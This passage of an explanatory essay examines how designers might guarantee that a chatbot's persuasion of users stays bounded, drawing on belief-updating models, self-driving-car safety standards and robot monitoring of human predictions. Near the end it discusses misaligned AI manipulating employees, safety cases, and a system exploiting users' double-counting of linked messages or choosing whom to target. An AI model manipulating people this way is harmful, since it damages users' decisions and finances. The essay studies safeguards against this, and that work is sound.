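Predicting the average answer to each question gives the lowest possible error. This error is usually above zero because people answer the same question differently.

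Suppose the weak message in the example is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent. Bayes' rule predicts beliefs of 0.60 and 0.90. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, people would answer 0.61 and 0.83. Measured above the lowest possible error, the squared error is 0.11² + 0.33² = 0.121 for the naive rule and 0.01² + 0.07² = 0.005 for Bayes' rule, so the completeness of Bayes' rule is 0.96. The looser theory has a completeness of 1.00, but only because it allows every rising pair of answers, including the right one. A high completeness therefore means little unless restrictiveness is also reasonably high.

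Researchers have published both scores for several models of choice and belief. Fudenberg and his colleagues scored prospect theory, which models how people value gambles by assuming that they misweigh probabilities and that each extra unit of money matters less to them. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) scored two models of belief updating in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*. Participants saw a ball drawn from one of several bags and stated how likely each bag was to be the source. In the noise-only model, people apply Bayes' rule imprecisely. The other model adds attention, so that people also give too much weight to the bag that the ball's colour is most typical of.

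| Model | Task | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three parameters | Valuing gambles | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, probability weighting only | Valuing gambles | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Noise only | Beliefs, two bags | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Noise and attention | Beliefs, two bags | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Noise only | Beliefs, three to five bags | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Noise and attention | Beliefs, three to five bags | 0.92 | 0.91 |

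The two studies use different naive rules, so the scores for gambles and beliefs are not comparable, though they are informative within each study. Prospect theory fits real data very well, but it also fits invented data fairly well, so its success is weaker evidence than it appears.

The noise-only model shows why it is risky to draw H from a narrow set of experiments. With two bags it fits as well as any model could, and it is quite restrictive. But most people under-react with two bags and over-react with three. A designer who relied on the two-bag scores would have had good evidence for excluding over-reaction from H, but would have been wrong about most people once a question had three possible answers.

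Restrictiveness also depends on what the researcher counts as conceivable, so part of the boundary is set before anything is measured. Fudenberg and colleagues say this judgment rests on intuition and prior knowledge. They assumed that nobody values a clearly better gamble less than a worse one. Dropping that assumption raised prospect theory's score from 0.29 to 0.35, and modest changes in how they generated the invented data moved it between 0.17 and 0.41.

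### Formulas and parameter values

In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) separates what a theory's formula excludes from what its usual parameter values exclude. On her scale, which differs somewhat from the earlier one, prospect theory's formula has a restrictiveness of 0.14. Adding a distribution of plausible parameter values, centred on results from a meta-analysis of 812 estimates, raises this to 0.96, so nearly all of the exclusion comes from the parameter values.

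Prospect theory's parameter values did not carry over well to a new setting. For gambles over gains, versions of the theory drawn from the plausible values had an average completeness of 0.64. For gambles over losses, with the same group of people, the average was −0.29, which is worse than guessing the midpoint between the two possible outcomes, even though Einsiedler used values from earlier research on losses. The formula scored 0.98 when she fitted its parameters to the loss data, so the problem was the values rather than the formula. A designer who excludes people with unusual parameter values would be relying on the part of the theory that did worst here.

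### What good scores can miss

The previous section described a person who ignores 999 messages in 1,000 and does the harmful thing after the other one. Suppose a class predicts her response to the 999 messages perfectly but predicts no effect for the exception. Its mean squared error is 0.001. If the naive rule's error is 0.04, the class has a completeness of about 0.98. The missed exception doesn't affect its restrictiveness, which is calculated only from invented data. A class can therefore do very well on both measures and still fail to predict the harmful response.

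Unusual people affect the scores even less. In Fudenberg and colleagues' study, the mean squared error was 98 for the naive rule, 64 for prospect theory and 62 for the best possible predictor. Most of the error came from variation between answers to the same question, which completeness does not count against a theory. For example, 179 people in the same data set valued a 95 per cent chance of winning 20 Swiss francs. Their average answer was 15.16 francs, but the answers ranged from 1 to 20, so at least one person would apparently have given up an almost certain 20 francs for 1 franc. A theory that predicts 15.16 still gets the best possible score for this gamble.

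Einsiedler also has a version of completeness that compares the whole distribution of answers. A single fitted rule from prospect theory, which scored 0.97 on average answers, scores only 0.29 on this version. This version better reflects how much people differ, but it still gives little weight to small minorities. A theory that failed to describe one person in a thousand, but described everyone else in her data correctly, would lose less than 0.0001 from its score.

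Data cleaning can also hide unusual behaviour. Ba and colleagues left answers that moved in the wrong direction out of most of their analyses. When the ball supported a bag that was already the likely one, nearly 30 per cent of answers did this. Putting these answers back hardly changed the averages, but a designer looking for people to include in H would want to start with the people who gave them.

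### The case that boundaries are only assumed

Suppose a class of human models predicts that people who consult a chatbot will usually choose the better of two funds, but most of them choose the worse one. The class may be wrong, but these people may instead have wanted something other than high returns, believed that the chatbot had inside knowledge, or read only half of what it wrote. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because a hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with assumptions from outside it, called auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

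How much a failed prediction lowers researchers' confidence in the class depends on how sure they are of the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose they initially give the class a 90 per cent chance of being right and the auxiliary assumptions a 70 per cent chance, independently. Suppose also that the prediction could not fail if both were right, and was equally likely to fail in all other cases. After the failure, the probability that the class is right falls only to 73 per cent, while the probability that the auxiliary assumptions are right falls to 19 per cent. The researchers would reasonably conclude that the participants had misunderstood something, and keep the class.

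A person's goals are particularly hard to infer, because even complete knowledge of her behaviour doesn't determine them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns goals into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce the observed behaviour.

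Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, does not work here. Suppose a user gives her savings to a charity that a chatbot recommended. One simple explanation is that she wants to do exactly what she does and is perfectly rational. Another is that she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst available action. A third is that she wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Most people would find it sensible to say that she is generous but also wants security and got carried away, but this explanation is more complicated than any of the other three.

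Here, one explanation is simpler than another if a shorter computer program can describe it, so the argument depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but think the result holds for reasonable languages. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They conclude that inferring goals requires normative assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which observation alone cannot supply.

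The theorem is a smaller problem for a guarantee about persuasion than for reward learning. The persuasion effect is a change in a belief or in the probability of a choice, so researchers who knew a person's behaviour completely could calculate it without knowing her goals. The theorem does apply if a designer defines H as "people who pursue their interests with small errors", because any behaviour fits that description for some set of interests. The theorem also makes it harder to forbid manipulation specifically. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own goals, but applying that definition requires first deciding what those goals are.

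The choice of prior beliefs gives researchers almost as much freedom. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), the psychologists Bowers and Davis argued that Bayesian models of the mind are close to unfalsifiable, because researchers can adjust the priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data. One of their examples, a test for cancer, shows how easy this is. Half a per cent of patients have the cancer. The test is positive for 99.5 per cent of patients with the cancer (its hit rate) and 1 per cent of those without it, so a patient who tests positive has a 33 per cent probability of having the cancer. Bowers and Davis cite a study in which 95 of 100 doctors answered a similar question with roughly the test's hit rate.

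This looks like clear base-rate neglect, but 99.5 per cent is also what Bayes' rule gives someone who thinks that two thirds of the patients have cancer. That explanation is unconvincing when the question states the base rate. Chatbot users, however, are rarely given a base rate, and a researcher who asks only for a user's final belief can choose whatever prior makes the user look rational. Shmaya and Yariv's theorem on Bayesian updating, described earlier, is the general version of this point.

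Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why and how researchers use Bayesian models, and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. They argued that if people solve a problem optimally, this justifies explaining their behaviour by the purpose it serves (a teleological explanation). Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that researchers in practice also treat a model's success as evidence that people are near optimal.

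Both sides have a point, but a guarantee needs more than either kind of explanation. An explanation in terms of purpose can be illuminating even if many people do not fit it, whereas each of those people is a potential gap in a guarantee. Bowers and Davis worry about the flexibility of the general approach, but a particular Bayesian model whose prior, likelihoods and utilities are written down in advance can fail. A designer who publishes H before the tests can't repair it afterwards without anyone noticing.

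Researchers often don't know what people paid attention to, either. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) shows that a perfect Bayesian who takes in only part of a message can seem to over-react or under-react to the whole. Suppose a product review begins with praise that has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the product. A reader who starts from even odds, applies Bayes' rule to the praise and stops there ends with a belief of 0.80, whatever the rest of the review says. If the rest is a caveat with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, the full review justifies only 0.67, and her β seems to be 2. If the rest is further praise with a likelihood ratio of 2, the full review justifies 0.89, and her β seems to be 2/3.

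### The case that tests can support a boundary

Researchers can also test auxiliary assumptions. Suppose that in the example with the failed prediction they had first checked that participants understood the task, raising the probability of the auxiliary assumptions from 70 to 98 per cent. The same failed prediction would then lower the probability that the class is right from 90 to 15 per cent. Enke and Zimmermann used a quiz for this purpose in their study of correlation neglect, which made misunderstood instructions a poor explanation for participants' errors.

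Experiments can test even the role of attention. In some sessions, Ba and colleagues recorded which bag participants clicked on first. When they removed the cue that made one bag stand out, participants still gave too much weight to the bag they clicked on first, but with five bags they under-reacted instead of over-reacting. This is good evidence that attention causes part of the error. Such evidence is harder to get about users at home, but a developer could at least ask them what they remember of a reply.

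Passing a test can also count in favour of a class. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, building on Karl Popper's ideas, calls a test severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. Suppose a designer claims that fewer than one user in ten neglects correlation among ten linked messages. Researchers show such messages to 60 randomly chosen users, and one neglects the correlation. If the true share were one in ten or more, the researchers would find no more than one such user at most 1.4 per cent of the time, so the claim has passed a severe test. If they had shown each user a single message, the claim would have passed even if it were false, so the result would not support it.

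Severity also depends on auxiliary assumptions. If the ten-message test detects only half of the people who neglect correlation, a false claim could do this well up to 19 per cent of the time. That is a reason to improve the test and report how reliable it is, but the result is still more than an assumption.

Engineers routinely work with boundaries that they can refute but never confirm. In robust control, they design controllers that keep a machine stable even if their model of it is somewhat wrong. They describe the machine with a set of models, made up of a main model and every deviation from it up to a stated size, and allow for a limited amount of noise. This set plays the same role as the class H of human models. In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) ask whether any deviation and noise within the limits could have produced the observed measurements. If none could, the set is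 wrong. Otherwise it survives for now, though a future experiment may still refute it. Smith and Doyle therefore consider "validation" a misleading word. In *A time-domain approach to model validation*, Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) developed practical algorithms that answer the same kind of question directly from measurements recorded over time.

This method also works for the class discussed earlier, people whose beliefs stay within some distance e of the Bayesian answer. Suppose a designer sets e at 0.1 and allows people to misreport their belief by up to 0.05. A judge reports 0.68 when the Bayesian answer is 0.50. Within these limits she could have reported at most 0.65, so her answer shows that she falls outside the class. To include her, the designer must raise e to at least 0.13, which raises the ceiling on convictions from 0.75 to 0.81.

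If the designer had allowed for misreporting of up to 0.1, the same answer would have refuted nothing. Smith and Doyle describe the same ambiguity in machines, where an engineer can attribute the remaining error entirely to noise or entirely to the model. In practice, they say, engineers run many experiments to separate the two. Researchers can similarly ask a person many comparable questions, because random slips average out while a lasting error remains. The distinction matters for the guarantee because a judge who only misreports her belief still gives the verdict that her real belief supports.

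In robust control, an engineer can often run a motor at every speed it will reach in use, but nobody studying persuasion can try every conversation on every kind of person. The engineering example shows that a set of models can be useful without anyone proving it complete, but not that we can infer much about other conversations from testing a few.

### Numbers, formulas and the word "every"

How far evidence can test a boundary depends on what the boundary limits. The earlier ceiling of 0.65 rests on the claim that every user follows the Grether model with a ratio α/β of at least 0.82, whatever the system writes. This claim contains a number, a formula and a statement about all users and all messages.

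Researchers can check whether a person falls within a limit on a parameter, such as the 0.82, by estimating that parameter from the person's answers. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains that taking logarithms makes the Grether model linear, so ordinary linear regression can estimate its exponents. Suppose a woman sees a report with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Starting from even odds, she reports a belief of 0.66, which gives a β of 0.78. Starting from 0.3, she reports 0.52, which gives an α of 0.69. Her ratio α/β is 0.88 and her ceiling on convictions is 0.63, so she is inside the class. If her second answer had been 0.54, her ratio would have been 0.76 and her ceiling 0.67, and she would have been outside it. Two answers are not enough, but the estimate becomes more precise as she answers more questions.

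Data can refute a limit on the form of the model, such as the Grether formula itself, if the auxiliary assumptions hold. With a fixed β, a person's log odds must move in proportion to the strength of the evidence. A message that is right 90 per cent of the time is 5.4 times as strong as one that is right 60 per cent of the time, so it should move her log odds 5.4 times as far. On Augenblick and colleagues' curve, it moves people's only 3.6 times as far. If the participants believed the stated accuracies and started from even odds, one fixed β cannot describe them. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* also cites a 2025 study in which Chan derived the Grether model from a set of axioms and found experimental support for it. These results need not conflict, because a formula can fit well over the range that one experiment covers and fail over a wider one.

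A limit on unseen people or unseen messages remains an assumption, however good the estimates and tests are. Someone who correctly discounts up to ten linked messages but treats fifty as independent would look exactly like a Bayesian in every experiment with ten messages or fewer. Researchers could detect her mistake by testing fifty messages, but that test would miss someone who makes the same mistake only at two hundred. They could extrapolate from a trend, and a steady trend is a better basis than none, but they would still be assuming that it continues among messages nobody has sent. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, the noise-only model fitted the two-bag data perfectly, but adding a third bag turned under-reaction into over-reaction.

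## Guarantees that state and monitor their assumption about people

Designers of self-driving cars also rely on assumptions about people, because no safety proof can cover everything the driver ahead might do. No test can fully confirm these assumptions, so carmakers have written them down, and roboticists have built robots that check such assumptions while they operate.

### How carmakers state what they assume

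*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by researchers at Mobileye and Intel, considers a car surrounded by others on a highway. If they all swerve into it, it cannot avoid a crash, so a car that had to be safe whatever others did could never go on the road. Test drives are not a practical alternative to assumptions about other drivers, because showing that a car causes less than one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Engineers would have to repeat those miles whenever they changed a line of the car's planning software. The paper therefore proposes responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that provably prevent collisions if other drivers stay within stated limits.

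The simplest rule sets the distance to the car in front:

minimum gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b_r. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b_r and b_f. With these values, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the gap must be at least 34 metres.

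Only b_f describes a stranger's behaviour. Hasuo excludes a front car that stops dead because a comet hits it. Covering that case would take a gap of 59 metres. In a single lane, allowing for every driver who doesn't reverse therefore adds 25 metres to the gap, whereas a persuasion guarantee becomes vacuous if it has to allow for every conceivable listener.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) turned this practice into a standard, IEEE 2846-2022. About 30 organizations helped write it, including Ford, Uber and Waymo. Jack Weast of Intel, who chaired the group, told Fierce Electronics (*New safety standard governs self-driving cars*) that the group had to give up the idea of perfect safety, because a perfectly safe car would drive at 5 miles an hour or not at all.

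The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022), an overview of the draft, defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several traffic scenarios and each kind of road user, the standard lists the quantities for which designers must assume a limit. When a car passes a pedestrian, for example, these include the pedestrian's sideways speed and reaction time.

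The listed limits are symbols such as v_max, whose values someone else has to supply. According to Hasuo, the values depend on traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicles. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (Weast, 2020) argues that industry and government must agree on them. German rules, for instance, let designers assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which would raise the gap in the example from 34 to 39 metres. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) adds guidance on choosing the values, validating them and updating them as a situation develops.

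Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, set each limit at the largest value they saw in almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking was 2.0 metres per second squared, a fifth of the German figure. Their braking limit for pedestrians walking in front of a car came from only three cases, and they doubt that it is representative.

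If the next case is like the earlier ones, the chance that it exceeds the largest of n earlier values is 1/(n + 1). That is one in four for the pedestrians and one in 329 for the vehicles. A designer who set the edge of H at the most persuadable participant in a study would likewise risk the next person falling outside it.

### What happens when someone exceeds a limit

Suppose the front car brakes at 10 instead of the assumed 8 and the rear car is 34 metres behind. If the rear car keeps braking at 4, it will hit the front car at about 6 metres per second. But it can avoid the crash by braking at 4.5, so a small violation needs only a small correction if the rear car detects the violation in time.

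Hasuo explains that legal liability for an accident falls on whoever broke the rules, not on a car that followed them. This makes manufacturers' liability more predictable, but it doesn't prevent the crash, and IEEE states that its standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that any assumed braking limit may usually but not always hold, since owners can fit better brakes or tyres. They write that treating a limit that is only probably true as the worst case "simply buries the problem".

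If designers applied IEEE's definition to persuasion, they would have to include base-rate neglect and correlation neglect in H, because experimenters have measured both. This rule is sensible, although it does not cover errors that nobody has looked for. Setting numerical limits would be harder for persuasion than for cars, because nobody has found a rough limit on how far a conversation can move a belief, whereas running speed has a rough physical limit. The fastest pedestrian in the IEEE overview runs at 12.4 metres per second, about the top speed of the best sprinters, so car designers can choose a limit that practically nobody will exceed.

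The rule about liability doesn't apply well to chatbots. Drivers pass a test and owe other people reasonable care, so it can be fair to blame a driver who breaks the rules. A chatbot's user has no duty to the developer to weigh evidence correctly. If she counts one report ten times and loses her savings, she is the victim, even though she exceeded the assumed limit.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

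A conditional guarantee states that the bound holds if users behave as some model in H does. A correct proof makes this conditional statement certain, but the guarantee protects a user only if she behaves that way.

Koopman and colleagues propose keeping the proof separate from the uncertainty about whether its assumptions hold. They divide driving conditions into small regions, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, and prove safety within each one where they can. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its region. They do this partly to keep cars useful, because few people would want a car that kept the long following distance needed on an icy hill when driving on dry pavement.

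A developer could prove a bound for users who have shown that they discount repeated claims, and allow the system fewer linked messages with everyone else. If the system puts 2 per cent of users in the wrong group, the bound may fail for those users, and the developer can publish that error rate next to the proof.

Stating the condition also lets auditors and users object to it, but users may be poor judges of whether it applies to them. "You count a repeated claim only once" will sound true to many people who count it more than once without noticing, like many of the students in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments.

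A developer could put such conditions in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes a safety case framework for AI systems that companies use internally and that might manipulate people there. It claims that safety cases for 2025 systems can use an inability argument, an argument that the system cannot manipulate people well enough to pose an unacceptable risk.

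If the evidence for inability comes from experiments on volunteers, the argument assumes that employees are no easier to manipulate than the volunteers were, which is doubtful for people who work with the system all day. The argument may also not hold for long, since the paper notes that AI systems approach or exceed human persuasiveness in some domains. According to the paper, once systems become capable enough, safety cases will have to show that the safeguards around them are sufficient.

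### Showing where the guarantee fails

A graded guarantee gives the bound for a series of widening classes, so readers can see how much the bound depends on where the class is drawn. For the judge in the courtroom example, let H contain everyone who follows the Grether model with β = 1 and α, the weight on the prior, at or above some minimum. If the prosecutor sends one report, the ceiling on convictions is 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^α, with α set to the lowest value in H. If he sends four empty reports first, the judge discounts her prior five times instead of once, so α⁵ replaces α in the formula.

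| Lowest α in H | Ceiling with one report | Conviction rate he can reach with four empty reports first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one report, the ceiling rises gradually as the class widens, and a promise of at most 0.75 holds as long as nobody's α is below about 0.52. With the empty reports, the same promise fails if anyone's α is below 0.88. The average α in the sequential experiments that Benjamin reviewed was 0.88, so a class with that as its minimum would probably leave out many people. Most of those experiments also found a β below 1, which lowers the ceiling, so a complete version would have to vary both parameters.

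A developer who knows how α varies among users can also bound the average. Suppose that 70 per cent of judges have an α of at least 0.8, 25 per cent are between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest are lower. The lowest group has no useful bound of its own, so its conviction rate is counted as 1. With one report, the average conviction rate is then at most 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.70.

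A graded guarantee does not make the system less useful and needs no data about individual users, but it widens the class only in directions that somebody has chosen. A judge with α = 1 who treats linked reports as independent would appear to belong in the top row, although that row's ceiling does not hold for her. A developer could add a column for linked messages, but not for an error that nobody has thought of. A company would also be tempted to advertise only the top row.

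### A drone that doubts its own predictions

Publishing the boundary does not show whether a particular user is inside it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses the corresponding problem for a small drone flying around a person on foot.

The drone predicts her steps with the Boltzmann model, in which she is more likely to take steps that lead directly to her destination. Fisac and colleagues use the parameter λ to measure how well the model predicts her at the moment, not how rational she is, since someone who walks around a coffee spill that the drone can't see is not irrational. After each step, the drone updates the probability of each value of λ by Bayes' rule:

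new Pr(λ) = Pr(her step | λ) × old Pr(λ) / [ sum over all values of λ of Pr(her step | λ) × old Pr(λ) ]

For example, suppose she can step in four directions, a step towards her destination is worth 1, any other step is worth 0, and λ is either 6 or 0. If λ is 6, she steps towards her destination 99.3 per cent of the time and in each other direction 0.25 per cent of the time. If λ is 0, she steps in each direction 25 per cent of the time.

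The drone starts by giving both values of λ equal probability. After she takes three steps towards her destination, it gives a probability of 98 per cent to λ being 6 and 0.6 per cent to a step to her left. If it accepts a collision risk of up to 1 per cent, it may pass on her left. Then she steps to the right. The probability that λ is 6 drops to 38 per cent, and the probability of a step to the left rises to 16 per cent, so the drone has to keep clear on that side too.

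The drone also gives less weight to older steps, because how well the model fits can change over time. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying near them. When people walked around an obstacle unknown to the drone, the version that updated λ almost always kept a safe distance, while versions with a fixed high or low λ came closer to them. The updating version also reached its goal sooner.

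This guarantee is weaker than a bound that holds for every path a person could walk. Designers choose the acceptable risk, and the drone estimates a flight's risk from its most dangerous moment alone. That estimate is too low because risk accumulates over the flight, though the drone can reduce the error by constantly replanning.

### When no model in the class fits

A low λ for one destination may only mean that the person is going somewhere else. An ordinary Bayesian comparison can identify the best model in a class, but it can't show that all of them are bad. If two models start out equally likely and give an observed action probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, the first ends up with a posterior probability of 91 per cent, even though the action was very unlikely under both.

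In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore estimate λ together with the person's aim. If λ is low for every aim in the robot's model, the robot concludes that none of them explains the person's behavior.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee. The robot's model of what people might care about included distance to a table and to a laptop, but not to the person's body. When people steered the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right aim with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they steered it away from their own bodies, the robot's confidence was correctly low for every aim.

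In another trial with a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to steer away from the laptop, and the robot became confident from such a demonstration that they cared about the laptop. Other people did not steer around the laptop, so the robot was less confident when it considered all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues regard this confusion as a basic limitation that only more varied input can resolve.

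A best-fitting model at the edge of the assumed class can also be a warning. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), a robot narrows a range of possible safety preferences each time a user corrects it. If nothing in the range fits, the remaining set provably shrinks to zero volume at the edge of the range. Similarly, if estimates of a listener's α keep landing on the lowest value in H, the class is probably too narrow.

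*Active Inference with People* (2026) recommends checking a model's predictions during an experiment if the model is also used to select what participants see next. Without these checks, a wrong model may lead to poor questions, and the experiment may never collect the answers that would reveal the error. A chatbot that uses a model of the user to select its messages carries the same risk.

### Monitoring a listener

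A chatbot could keep a similar score of how well H predicts each user, but it should respond to a poor fit differently from the drone. When the drone's predictions fail, it lowers λ, treats almost any step as possible and keeps its distance. But messages have no effect on a judge with λ = 0, so a chatbot that lowered λ whenever it failed to predict a user would treat her as harder to persuade just when its predictions of her were worst. It should instead assume that she belongs to a wider class, and send her fewer linked messages or decline to advise her on that subject.

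The monitor must also distinguish a persuaded user from a well-informed one. In the earlier example of a report shown twice, a belief of 0.7 instead of 0.5 indicated double-counting, but 0.7 would be correct if the user had found an independent report of equal strength elsewhere. Telling these cases apart would require tracking what else she has been reading, which would seriously intrude on her privacy.

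Two errors can also cancel out and go undetected. A user who gives every report half its proper weight, but counts both copies of a repeated report, ends up at 0.5, the same as an ideal reasoner. After four copies she is at 0.7, while the ideal reasoner is still at 0.5. The monitor can detect the difference only after the system has sent the messages that exploit it.

The monitor needs time to establish even a visible difference. Suppose it starts out 95 per cent sure that a user belongs in H, and that individual answers vary around 0.5 or 0.7 as much as in the earlier example. If she is outside H, the monitor will typically need about six answers to reach even odds that she is, and she may have signed a loan agreement after two.

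A developer could test people earlier by asking consenting users at sign-up to judge linked messages about an invented subject. The results might not carry over to subjects the users care about. A system could also use the results to choose its targets, so the developer should hide them from the system and keep them in a separate filter that can only restrict messages.

False alarms also do harm. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million users are outside H, and that the monitor flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It correctly flags 9,000 people, misses 1,000 and wrongly restricts 49,500, so about 85 per cent of the flagged users get a less useful service unnecessarily. Some of them may be responding differently because of a divorce or an illness, and may need the help more than most.

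### People who respond to the system

Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person does not react to the drone. If people do react, a safety margin based on their past behaviour can fail. Engineers often set such a margin by conformal prediction, in which they compare many earlier predictions with what people did and choose a margin that would have covered, say, 95 per cent of the errors. That margin will cover the next error with about the same probability if the next person behaves like the earlier ones.

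*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticizes margins calculated from simulations of people walking without a robot. A robot that uses such a margin changes where people walk, so the guarantee no longer applies. Recalculating the margin changes the robot's behaviour, which in turn affects how people walk. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and updates the robot's policy in steps while allowing for the change in people's behaviour.

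*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) gives conditions under which repeated recalculation settles down, which it does not always do. For example, if people's reactions mean that the required margin is always 1 metre plus half the current one, the margin approaches 2 metres, but if it is 1 metre plus 1.2 times the current one, the margin grows without limit. Binny tested the method only in simulations with two or three moving agents.

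A guarantee might itself change how users respond to a chatbot. Suppose a developer limits linked messages to three and advertises that the system is certified. If patients respond by giving each message twice its proper weight, the highest rate at which the system can persuade them to stop their medicine rises from 0.18 to 0.41 in the earlier example. Learning can also change people. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows that even a correct estimate of how someone weighs information becomes inaccurate as she learns. A guarantee about persuasion should therefore include the date of the measurements behind it, and the developer should repeat those measurements regularly even if the system stays the same.

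Regulators of self-driving cars already require checks after release. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their cars perform, and each car must record safety data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rules, explains that manufacturers must also describe the conditions a car is meant for, including the traffic around it, and revise their list of hazards as they learn from incidents. The draft set no numerical performance limits, so manufacturers must argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is reasonable.

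Such monitoring works for cars partly because a crash is hard to overlook. A user who chose a bad loan because of a chatbot may never find out that another loan was better, so complaints will miss many cases. A developer could instead randomly assign consenting users to the normal system or to one that gives neutral information, and compare their decisions some weeks later. With about 3,800 people in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 33 per cent in the share who take the loan. This is a small study for a large service, but participants would have to reveal what they did with their money. It also measures only the average effect, and some users will already have taken the loan by the time it shows that a guarantee was false.
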